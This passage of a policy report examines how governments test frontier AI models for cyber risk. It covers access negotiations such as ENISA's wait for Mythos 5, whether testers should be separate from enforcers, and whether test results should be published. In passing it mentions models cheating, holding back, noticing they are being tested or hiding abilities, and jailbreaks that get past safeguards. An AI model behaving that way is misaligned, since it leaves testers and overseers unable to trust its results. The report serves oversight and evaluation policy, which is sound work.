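| South Korea: AI safety institute | ETRI | Helped analyse cyber tests of agents | Ran its own tests in one exercise | Science ministry enforces the AI Basic Act |
| Singapore: AI safety institute | Nanyang Technological University | Mostly broader AI safety; a separate agency handles national cybersecurity | Ran the main tests in all three exercises | No general AI law |
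| Canada: AI safety institute | Federal industry department | Helped analyse cyber tests; a separate centre defends networks | No model runs recorded in the exercises | No AI regulator to advise |
| China: filing system | Cyberspace Administration | Tests mainly for content; research institutes study cyber risk | Companies must file many public services before launch | The regulator runs the system |

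## Should access to models depend on consent or on law?

A government that wants to test a closed model before its release has to get access from the developer. British and American testers can only ask for it. The European Commission can demand access and fine a company that refuses, although its legal claim is weaker until the model goes on sale in Europe.

People who favour voluntary access say that a willing company shares its models earlier and lets testers see more. Those who favour a legal right to access say that a company can withdraw voluntary access, and that its government can force it to. The EU's long effort to get access to Anthropic's Mythos, an American model, gives each side some evidence.

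### How ENISA got Mythos 5

No EU body received Mythos Preview in April 2026. TechRepublic's *Locked Out of Claude Mythos, EU Turns to ChatGPT 5.5* reported that Anthropic met EU officials several times that spring but held no direct talks on access. Meanwhile, OpenAI offered the EU its own model, GPT-5.5, which AISI had found to be about as good as Mythos Preview at cyber tasks.

In May, 30 members of the European Parliament from six political groups wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president, asking that ENISA get access. A parliamentary committee invited Anthropic to a hearing, but the company declined, citing short notice. According to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that once the Commission's enforcement powers began in August, it would make sure it got access to Mythos if it needed to.

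Anthropic met the Commission in San Francisco on 29 May and then invited it to arrange access for ENISA, according to Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model*. ENISA was to join Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for selected users, but the EU first had to set up a secure way to use the model. A source quoted in Pisonero Hernández's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model* said the priority was to agree on the terms.

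Two weeks later, on 12 June, the US government banned foreign use of Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) explained that the order covered even the company's own foreign employees, so the company had to disable both models for all customers. The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June, but Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay* reports that Mythos 5 remained available only to approved American organisations after that.

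Negotiations over how far ENISA could use the model continued through the summer, according to Nieuws.nl's *EU-cyberwaakhond test Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI* (2026). On 10 September, Regnier confirmed that ENISA had Mythos 5 and was testing it. ENISA did not get the newer Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic had released nine days earlier.

OpenAI gave ENISA access much more quickly. Newman (2026) reported in *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model* that ENISA already had OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Cyber model. ENISA then got GPT-6 Astra within about a week of the model's release on 3 September.

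American restrictions explain only part of ENISA's wait. The June order was in force for 18 of the roughly 100 days between Anthropic's offer and the confirmed access. Informal limits may have lasted longer, but the EU also needed time to prepare, and the two sides disagreed about terms.

### What Britain and the United States had by then

| | Mythos Preview (April) | Mythos 5 (June) | Mythos 5.1 (1 September) | GPT-6 Astra (3 September) |
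|---|---|---|---|---|
| US agencies | NSA and CAISI had it by late April | Among the first users | Comparable US organisations reportedly had it | Little is public |
| Britain's AISI | Tested it in April | Testing it by late July | Reportedly not before release | Tested it before release |
| ENISA | No access | Access confirmed on 10 September | No access | Access about a week after release |

Until September, Britain had far better access to models than the EU, although it had no legal right to it. AISI helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch in June, and it was running Mythos 5 on its cyber ranges at least six weeks before ENISA's access became public.

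Then Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without first giving it to AISI to test. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* cited a *Financial Times* report that this had never happened before with a major model. British officials suspected that the company was conforming to the Trump administration's wishes. Anthropic has not publicly explained the decision.

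It is unclear whether the White House prompted Anthropic to restrict Mythos 5.1. Butcher (2026) writes in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* that a White House order did. But the request that *Politico* reported on 24 September was about models released three weeks after Mythos 5.1. A senior US official said the same policy applied to every new frontier model. Either American agencies had finished with GPT-6 Astra before AISI tested it, or the policy was less consistent than the official suggested.

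The evidence about the later request is better. According to Kelly, it came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) says the aim was to secure American systems before partners saw the models. That is reasonable, but delaying access leaves British hospitals less time to prepare.

The administration reversed the request in October, after lobbying by Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) described the change as a softer stance on international safety work. AISI gained no legal protection against another such request.

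### Access to what?

"Access" can mean several things, and a tester may have one kind without the others. The Next Web pointed out that ENISA was testing Mythos 5, but neither Anthropic nor the Commission had said which configuration.

| Kind of access | What the tester gets | Cyber question it helps answer |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface | The released model with its safeguards on | Can an ordinary customer get help with an attack? |
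| Version without safeguards | The model with its filters off and as few refusals as possible | What is the most the model could do for an attacker? |
| Internal reasoning | The full text the model writes while working on a task | Did the model cheat, hold back or notice the test? |
| Weights | The numbers that determine the model's behaviour | Could someone remove its protections by retraining it? |

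Any government can buy access to a model's public interface once the model is on sale, and that access is enough for a basic safeguard evaluation. To measure capability, a government needs the version without safeguards, which only the developer can supply if the model is closed.

Developers often show customers only a summary of a model's reasoning. A tester who sees the full reasoning has a better chance of noticing that the model found the answer online or identified the task as a possible test. The full reasoning is still imperfect evidence, since it may omit factors that affected the answer.

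Testers can answer most cyber questions without a model's weights. The main advantage of having them is that a tester can run the model on its own computers, so the developer never sees the test. This would suit a classified benchmark. A tester with the weights can also retrain the model to find out whether it was hiding an ability. But a leak of the weights would be disastrous, so *Secure third party access to frontier AI* (2026), a paper from the British defence think tank RUSI, matches types of access to their risks in an "Access–Risk Matrix".

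ENISA is allowed to use Mythos 5 only for defence, according to Techzine. That should be enough for a cybersecurity agency to find flaws in European systems, but it might not let ENISA measure how well the model attacks a network, which the AI Office would need to know.

ENISA got access to both companies' models by agreement. Some news reports attributed that access to the AI Act, citing Article 55, but that article only sets out providers' duties.

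Governments can test open-weight models without the developer's consent or a legal right of access, as CAISI did with GLM-5.2. These tests also indicate, after a delay, what closed models can do. But a warning is of limited use to a hospital if it comes months after criminals could have got the same ability from a closed model.

### The case for asking

Consent has produced the earliest access so far. AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before its release, and ENISA had access to the model a week after the release. A formal demand from the Commission would probably take longer.

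A willing developer can also help a tester get the best performance from a model. Its engineers know which tools and instructions work well, and they can say when a poor result looks wrong. A company acting under an order might supply only what the order lists. The Commission can punish misleading answers, but it would find it hard to punish a company for doing no more than the order requires.

Consent can also give testers access to models that a law might not cover. Anthropic has never put Mythos 5 on general sale, and the AI Office has little power over a model that nobody offers in the EU. Techzine describes Fable 5 as the same model with more restrictions, so the Commission could perhaps argue that the underlying model was already on the European market. But a dispute over that could take longer than ENISA's negotiations did.

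Competition between developers also helps testers get access. OpenAI offered its model to the EU while politicians were criticising Anthropic for withholding Mythos, and OpenAI had an obvious interest in looking more cooperative. If two companies' models have similar abilities, a tester that one company turns away can learn a good deal from the other's model. Competition helps little when a government asks both companies to stop, as the White House did in September.

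### The case for a legal right

Dacombe (2026), in *Britain can’t ban its way to AI power*, describes AISI's early access as patronage that depended on the "good grace" of American companies and, officials suspect, the US government. On this view, Britain's good record before September shows how well the arrangement works when everyone involved wants it to. But a tester also needs access when a company has something to hide or a foreign government objects.

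Reactions to the Mythos 5.1 report pointed to different reasons why access might be refused. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute argued that Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset, and that a British strategy relying on AISI beyond the next two years "is unserious". The American lawyer Preston Byrne suggested that Britain might get software earlier if it changed its approach to online speech. Byrne was speaking only for himself, but his comment shows how a government could attach unrelated conditions to access. The campaigner Ed Newton-Rex drew the opposite lesson to McBride's and called for compulsory independent testing.

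A legal right would also make the rules clearer for companies. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (ChinaTechNews, July 2026) reported, citing CNBC, that the administration had begun deciding which organisations could use the newest models. A White House official denied that it approved releases. A company in this position has to guess what a request means and what will happen if it refuses. After the June export order, Anthropic said governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a process set out in statute.

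However, a European law cannot cancel an American one. If the Commission had had its enforcement powers in June and had demanded access to Mythos 5, Anthropic would have faced a European fine for refusing and American penalties for complying. It would probably have obeyed the American government, since its offices and most of its staff are in the United States. It could also have avoided the European demand by leaving the EU market.

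A legal right of access is therefore most useful against a company that simply prefers not to share its models. It may also help a company turn down an informal request from Washington, but it offers little protection against a binding export order.

Some people hope that the threat of compulsion will be enough to make companies agree to give access. The timing of ENISA's access only loosely fits this idea. Anthropic made its offer soon after Regnier mentioned the August powers, but it didn't give access until more than five weeks after those powers took effect. It also expanded Project Glasswing to about 200 organisations, including NATO, so ENISA might have received access without the pressure. The Commission has not said whether the pressure made a difference.

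Britain could combine the two approaches by keeping its voluntary agreements and adding a legal right of access for when they fail. In August, Narayan defended voluntary testing but did not rule out legislation, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026). Companies might then start giving only what the law required. That risk seems worth taking if the government rarely used the right, because AISI currently has no other way to get access when an agreement fails.

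### What a delay costs

The choice between consent and law matters partly because either can delay access, and models improve while testers wait. If capability doubles every *d* months, a tester who waits *m* months for access falls behind by a factor of 2^(*m*/*d*).

AISI's latest estimate is that cyber time horizons double every 4.7 months. ENISA waited about three months after Anthropic's offer, and at that rate time horizons grow by about 56% in three months. If the best models could do two-hour tasks when the wait began, they could do tasks of just over three hours when it ended.

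| Wait | Factor if horizons double every 8 months | Factor if they double every 4.7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 17 days (between the reports of the White House request and of its reversal) | 1.05 | 1.09 |
| 1 month (about the longest US review) | 1.09 | 1.16 |
| 3 months (ENISA, from offer to access) | 1.30 | 1.56 |
| 5 months (ENISA, from the Mythos announcement to access) | 1.54 | 2.09 |

The first column of factors uses AISI's older estimate, from November 2025. AISI's newer estimate may already be too slow. However, The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* says it is unclear whether Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 started a faster trend or were a single jump.

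The formula gives the average effect of a delay, but models improve in steps. GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, failed against the Zero Energy network, but GPT-6 Astra, released in September, succeeded. A tester who had only the July model could have concluded that a network like this one was safe. In a two-month period with no important release, the same delay might have made almost no difference.

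The calculation also leaves out any other good model the tester may have. ENISA got Mythos 5 months late, but by then it had GPT-6 Astra, which was only a week old. It was therefore closer to the frontier than the table suggests, although it had lost three months when it could have been using Mythos 5 to look for flaws in European systems.

A short delay just before release, like AISI's 17 days, can also do more harm than the formula implies, because it may leave the developer no time to fix a safeguard before the public gets the model.

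### What would settle the argument

The Commission had not announced a compulsory evaluation of any model by late November, so nobody knows how well the European right works. The first one should show how long it takes to go from a formal demand to a working test. If it takes a week or two, the argument that consent is faster will be much weaker. If the provider goes to court and the Commission waits longer than ENISA did for Mythos 5, asking for consent will look better.

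The version of the model the testers receive will matter as much as the speed. In a compulsory evaluation, testers with only the public interface would learn little more than a customer could. Access to the model without safeguards, along with its full reasoning, would match or exceed what AISI has by agreement.

A clear refusal of a voluntary test would also be informative. Mythos 5.1 is not a clear case, because Anthropic has not given its reasons and the White House may have been involved. If a developer refused AISI access for its own commercial reasons, then gave the same model to the AI Office because the law required it, that would be strong evidence for a legal right of access. If the developer instead withdrew the model from Europe, the law would have deprived European defenders of a useful tool without getting testers access to it.

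## Should testers be separate from enforcers, and should they publish?

If testers found that an easy jailbreak let people use a new model for skilled hacking, AISI would tell the provider and ministers, the AI Office could order a fix, and the NSA might tell the provider and few others. These responses differ because governments disagree about how much testers should publish and whether they should be able to punish companies.

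The two disagreements are linked because a tester that can't punish companies has to persuade them, and publishing results is one of the few ways it can put pressure on them. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* argues that American testing already has little influence over what happens to models. If a government also keeps the results private, it loses much of the influence that remains.

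### The case for keeping them apart

Companies are likely to share more with a tester that cannot fine them, and the difference may be greatest for vague worries that no formal request would cover. An engineer who suspects that a new model sometimes gets past its own filters could tell a tester where to look, but if a regulator were doing the testing, the company's lawyers would probably advise the engineer to answer only written questions.

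Separation also makes it easier for testers to admit mistakes, as AISI did with the faulty network setting in Zero Energy. If AISI had been a regulator and had already used that result to keep GPT-6.2 Astra off the market, OpenAI's lawyers would have cited the fault in court, and AISI's managers would have had a strong reason to play it down. A regulator also needs tests that stay the same long enough for companies to know what counts as failing, while researchers looking for unexpected abilities need to keep changing their tests.

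But the argument for separation requires limits on what the tester tells the regulator. If the tester passed on everything it heard, companies would treat the two bodies as one organisation. The tester should still report serious dangers, such as a model that can shut down a power grid, even if doing so damages a company's trust.

### The case for one body

When a finding passes from one organisation to another, someone has to explain it and someone else has to decide whether it deserves attention. That takes time, and the provider may be days from releasing the model. If one body both tests and enforces, the person who found a jailbreak can tell the enforcement lawyers which fix would work, then test the model again once the provider says it has made the fix.

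A single body is also easier to hold responsible. If a separate tester gives a warning and the regulator does nothing, the tester can say it did its job and the regulator can say the evidence was inconclusive.

A company that is hiding something serious is unlikely to admit it, even to testers it has good relations with. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), by Miles Brundage and colleagues, proposes four levels of assurance, from a time-limited audit to continuous checking that should work even if the company is trying to deceive the auditors. Good relations help most at the lower levels. The highest level needs such deep access that few companies would grant it unless a law or a large customer required it.

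### Air accident investigators

Under international rules, the purpose of an air accident investigation is to prevent further accidents, not to assign blame. The United States made its National Transportation Safety Board fully independent of the transport department in 1975, so the board can criticise the department's aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which may have approved the design that failed. The EU has no equivalent for AI, so if the AI Office misses a warning about a model, no separate body has the job of finding out why.

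The board cannot fine an airline or ground an aircraft. It publishes recommendations, and the transport department has 90 days to answer those addressed to it. The regulator may reject a recommendation but must do so publicly.

Aviation also offers some evidence that people are more candid with a body that cannot punish them. In 1975 the FAA set up a programme for pilots and others to report safety problems, including their own mistakes. It soon arranged for NASA to receive the reports instead, because people were reluctant to confess to the organisation that could take away their licences. NASA removes identifying details before it shares the reports, and it has received more than two million.

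That solution would not work well for frontier models. Tens of thousands of pilots could have written a given report, but only a few companies could have built an unreleased model that takes over well-protected networks. The regulator would quickly guess which company had built it.

The larger problem with the comparison is that accident investigators arrive after a crash, whereas a pre-deployment evaluation takes place before release. Its closest equivalent in aviation is certification, in which a regulator checks a new design before airlines can fly it. The enforcer oversees that testing, although the FAA delegates much of the work to manufacturers' own employees. After two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, Congress tightened the rules on delegation. So aviation supports separating incident investigation from enforcement, but not separating pre-release testing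 from it.

It also shows that a body can demand evidence without having the power to punish. The American board can issue subpoenas and take control of wreckage. METR, which investigated the attack on Hugging Face, had six days and depended on OpenAI's cooperation. A public investigator with the board's powers could have insisted on seeing the records.

### Nuclear regulators and their experts

Most nuclear regulators employ fewer scientists than they need, so several countries have technical support organisations that do the analysis and leave the decision to the regulator. Belgium's regulator has a subsidiary for this, Bel V, and Germany relies heavily on GRS, a non-profit company.

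France had one of the largest, the IRSN, with about 1,700 staff, more than three times as many as the regulator it advised. The regulator might ask whether a reactor with cracked pipes could keep running. The IRSN would give a technical opinion, which it normally published, and the regulator would decide. Outsiders could see where the regulator had not followed the IRSN's advice. The AI Office is moving towards a similar arrangement, with a small staff of its own and a consortium that runs cyber tests on request.

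But on 1 January 2025 France merged the IRSN into the regulator, largely because the government wanted faster decisions for a new programme of reactors. Many of the institute's staff objected that managers with deadlines would put pressure on the experts. The law requires the new authority to keep expert assessment distinct from decisions, so some of the separation remains within the single organisation. It is too early to say how well this works. Still, France decided after decades of experience that separate expertise was too slow, and tests of AI models have to be much faster than reviews of reactors.

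The comparison with AI is weakest on bargaining power. An operator cannot start a reactor without the regulator's approval, so it has a strong reason to answer the experts' questions until they are satisfied. An AI provider can release its model while the AI Office is still asking questions. Reactors also run for decades, so experts have time to study each one, whereas a provider may replace a model within months.

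### Who pays the tester

A tester without enforcement powers can still have reasons to go easy on a company, depending partly on who funds the tester.

| Who pays | Example | Reason to go easy on a company | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxpayers | AISI, CAISSI | Ministers want national companies to succeed | Protect the director's job and right to publish |
| A regulator, through a contract | The Capgemini consortium | The contractor may sell other services to AI companies | Keep contractors away from tests of their own clients |
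| The provider | External evaluators under the EU's Code of Practice | The evaluator wants to be hired again | Let someone else choose the evaluator |
| Public funds, perhaps with providers' fees | The planned EU evaluation capacity | It helps providers comply and also informs their regulator | Set rules in advance on what the regulator sees |

A state-funded tester still has to please the government, even though it has no client to please. CAISI is also the industry's main contact in government, so its staff may hesitate to embarrass companies whose cooperation they need. Political pressure can also work against a particular company. In April the government removed CAISI's director, Collin Burns, who had worked at Anthropic. Transformer reports that people attributed his removal partly to the administration's dislike of that company. Anthropic could reasonably wonder whether the government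 would treat its models fairly.

Companies sometimes ask for their tester to have more resources. In early June, OpenAI called for CAISI to be strengthened, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. OpenAI may want better tests, but a developer could also prefer a well-funded voluntary tester to a regulator.

Contractors that produce tests may have financial ties to AI developers. In October, FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) described Scale's DualChem, a test that should help agencies judge models' risks in chemistry. Scale sells data and services to AI developers, including Meta, which bought 49% of the company in 2025. These ties don't show that DualChem is biased, but if the government took the same approach to cyber tests, it would want to know which developers had paid the contractor and who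 had seen the questions.

The best evidence about evaluators paid by the companies they check comes from factories in Gujarat, India. The factories chose and paid their own pollution auditors, who routinely reported readings just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan described an experiment in which they randomly assigned auditors to one group of factories, paid them from a central fund and had other people recheck some of the readings. These auditors became about 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory had met the standard, and the factories then reduced their pollution.

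Providers of frontier models could likewise pay into a fund, and the AI Office could choose the evaluator. American nuclear operators pay most of their regulator's costs through compulsory fees, without choosing who inspects them. Random assignment would be harder to copy, because few organisations can test a frontier model for cyber risk, whereas Gujarat had many people who could measure smoke. Rechecking may be more practical. If the AI Office had the Capgemini consortium occasionally repeat a test, every evaluator would know that someone might discover a careless or flattering report.

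The planned EU testing capacity has less of a conflict than it appears, because the AI Office already gets outside evaluators' reports under the Code. A provider that hired its evaluators would know that the AI Office would read the findings. However, a provider that expected a bad result could end the contract before there was a report. The Commission could prevent this by requiring evaluators to tell the AI Office when they start a test and why any test ended early.

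### How to find out whether separation works

AISI and the AI Office will sometimes examine the same model, AISI with the provider's consent and the AI Office using legal powers. Comparing what the provider told each body would be the most direct test of whether providers are more candid with testers who are not enforcers. If AISI regularly heard about weaknesses that providers had left out of their answers to the AI Office, that would be a good reason to keep testing separate from enforcement. If both bodies heard much the same, the only remaining argument for separation would be scientific independence.

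The argument for a single body depends on what companies do with findings when nobody can compel them to act. Without naming companies or describing the weaknesses, AISI could publish how many serious weaknesses it reported each year, how many were fixed before release, and how long the fixes took. If providers fixed nearly all of them before release, giving the tester a power to punish would add little. If providers often released models with serious weaknesses AISI had reported, Britain would need a body that could order fixes, though it need not be AISI.

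So far, there is more evidence for separating investigation from enforcement than for separating testing from enforcement. A sensible arrangement would give the tester a legal right of access to models and require the regulator to respond in writing to the tester's serious findings. This would keep scientists out of decisions about punishment and make their findings harder for the regulator to ignore.

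### The reported halt to CAISI's publications

On 9 June 2026, a week after President Trump signed the order on frontier models, the *Wall Street Journal*, citing unnamed sources, reported that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while the government carried out the order. CAISI would keep testing models for the government. According to Gizmodo's summary of the story, one of the officials was the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross. A White House spokeswoman told the *Journal* only that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda.

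Ted Budd, a Republican senator, objected on 26 June in a letter to Cairncross and the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios (Budd, 2026). The letter asked them to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible", because it helps the companies that build models and tests (Office of Senator Budd, 2026).

If there was a complete halt, it did not last long. CAISI released its 21-page assessment of the Chinese model GLM-5.2 on 17 July, with a description of its methods. Six days later it published a joint report with AISI on another Chinese model, Kimi K3. NIST has also posted an item on GLM-5.3, which came out in August, and draft guidance on measuring how much AI helps people do dangerous things.

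Yet in November ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, reported that the centre "has stopped publishing its research". That is too strong for the centre's work as a whole, but closer to the truth for American models, because none of the newer items that NIST lists is devoted to one. The GLM-5.2 assessment gave scores for named American models, but only for comparison. The text of the joint report on Kimi K3 gave American models' results as a group.

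The change may also be smaller than the headlines suggested. The last full test report on an American model in NIST's list appears to date from the Biden administration, when the institute worked with its British counterpart. Even before June, the model assessments published under the name CAISI had mostly covered Chinese models. The pause may have prevented the publication of reports on American models, but there is no public record of what CAISI was preparing.

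Some findings about Chinese models also stopped appearing. In November 2025, CAISI's evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking included a score for how closely the model followed the Chinese Communist Party's positions. In August, Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, complained to the commerce secretary that CAISI no longer published such results, even though it was supposed to do so where appropriate under Trump's AI plan. He also asked why the administration had blocked CAISI's reports.

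Neither the White House nor the centre appears to have announced a formal end to the pause, so the later reports are better described as exceptions than as a reversal. The framework for the new voluntary tests is also still private. In September the government reached an agreement with Protect Democracy over a lawsuit seeking the documents, but then refused to hand over the key ones, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

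### What AISI and the AI Office keep private

The AI Security Institute (AISI) publishes results for named models, but not everything someone would need to repeat the tests. When it compared open-weight models, it named GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro and described its tasks by skill and difficulty. Readers can learn how far a model got through a test network called The Last Ones without receiving a copy of the network.

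The AI Office has good reason to keep its cyber tests private, since a provider that knew what was in them could prepare for them. The AI Act also requires the Commission and the people who work for it to protect confidential information. Under the Code of Practice, providers publish summaries of their Model Reports where this is necessary to assess or reduce a systemic risk. The public may therefore see a provider's account of a test without seeing the AI Office's assessment of it.

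A government could publish some parts of a test and withhold others, though people who disagree about publication often assume it must release or withhold the whole test.

| Material | What outsiders could do with it | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Scores for a named model | Check the provider's claims | Criminals learn which model to try |
| Token budget, tools and number of attempts | Judge how hard the testers tried | Small |
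| Tasks and answers | Repeat the test | Models learn the answers in training |
| Full transcripts | Look for cheating and faulty tasks | Attackers copy the methods |
| Working jailbreaks and exploits | Confirm that a weakness is real | Attackers use them before anyone fixes the weakness |

### The case for secrecy

Published answers can end up in a model's training data by accident, but companies can also deliberately tailor their products to a test. In 2012 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American group funded by insurers, introduced a test of crashes into the front corner of a car on the driver's side. Manufacturers strengthened their cars, but four years later the institute ran the same test on the passenger's side of seven small SUVs that had done well on the driver's side, and only one would have earned its top rating.

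A provider could do something similar by blocking the specific jailbreaks in a published test but not close variations of them. The model's safeguards would then look better without being much harder to get past.

An unpublished test can still leak, because a tester who uses a model on the provider's computers sends the questions to the provider. NIST warned in its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro that the tasks in one "semi-private" test might already have been exposed this way. Keeping a test secret therefore requires technical protection as well as a rule against publishing it.

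Published test results are more open to misuse in cyber than in many other fields. A crash-test report doesn't help anyone cause a crash, but an attacker could use the full transcript of a successful run on a cyber range to get through a similar network. Nuclear regulators, for the same reason, publish much more about accidents than about sabotage. Security researchers often give a software company 90 days to repair a flaw before they describe it in public, and testers could similarly give AI developers time to fix jailbreaks before publishing them.

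But they would have to tell more than one company, because a jailbreak that works on one provider's model may also work on its rivals'. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), by Shayne Longpre and colleagues, therefore calls for a shared system that sends reports of a flaw to everyone who may be affected.

The arguments against publishing are strong for test answers, transcripts and working attacks, but weak for scores. Developers already advertise how good their models are at cyber tasks, so criminals have little need for a government report to choose one. If governments withhold their scores, customers have to rely on the developers' own.

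### The case for publication

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) shows how much a government can publish without helping attackers. It came out four days before the deadline that the model's developer, Moonshot AI, had set for releasing the weights. The model completed The Last Ones, a 32-step test, in one of ten attempts and averaged 17 steps, compared with 28.5 for the strongest American models. On ExploitBench, it never managed to run its own commands on the target, the most serious result, which the strongest models achieved on about half of the 41 tasks. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks.

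A hospital's security team could learn from the report that anyone would soon be able to download a model that sometimes takes over a small, badly defended network. The report also said that the network had no defenders and that the testers had used only a few benchmarks, so the team could judge how worried to be. An attacker would have learned very little from it about how to break in.

Publication also lets outsiders spot results that need explaining. The joint report gave GLM-5.2 a score of 24% on ExploitBench, but CAISI's own assessment, published the week before, gave it 21.4%. The difference is small and may have an innocent cause, such as different settings. NIST gave a similar explanation when DeepSeek V4 Pro scored lower in its tests on a public coding benchmark than in other evaluators' tests.

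Elected politicians also need published test results to question the government. Khanna quoted the finding about Kimi K3's safeguards when he asked the commerce secretary how the government planned to prevent incidents involving Chinese models. He could not have asked such a precise question about an American model that the centre had tested in private.

Publication matters most when people doubt the tester's independence, as CAISSI's critics do. The centre could answer them by committing in advance to a date and format for each report. It would then have to explain any missing report, and its staff could more easily resist requests to leave something out.

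Some findings will have to stay secret, but governments could give a few independent scientists security clearance to read the transcripts, examine the scoring and publish a short opinion on whether the conclusions were sound. That would not satisfy everyone, since the government would choose the scientists, but it would be much better than asking the public to trust a benchmark that nobody outside the agencies has examined.

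### How to measure the cost of openness

A tester could measure how much publication damages a test by writing 200 tasks, publishing a random 100 and keeping the rest private. If a model a year later solved 80 of the public tasks but only 60 of the private ones, publication would be the likely reason, because chance alone would rarely produce so large a gap. If the gap stayed close to zero over several generations of models, testers could publish more with little damage to their tests.

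The danger of misuse is harder to measure, but providers keep records of suspicious requests and could check whether attackers' instructions copy methods from public test reports. Agencies such as the NCSC could look for the same methods in real attacks. Frequent matches, or a single serious attack that clearly depended on a published transcript, would justify publishing less detail.

Testers could compare the number of errors that outsiders find in published reports with the number that cleared reviewers find in secret ones. The American agencies could start with a benchmark that the best models have already mastered, since it would no longer be much use for ranking them. They could remove any attack methods that still work on real systems and let independent researchers look for mistakes in the rest.
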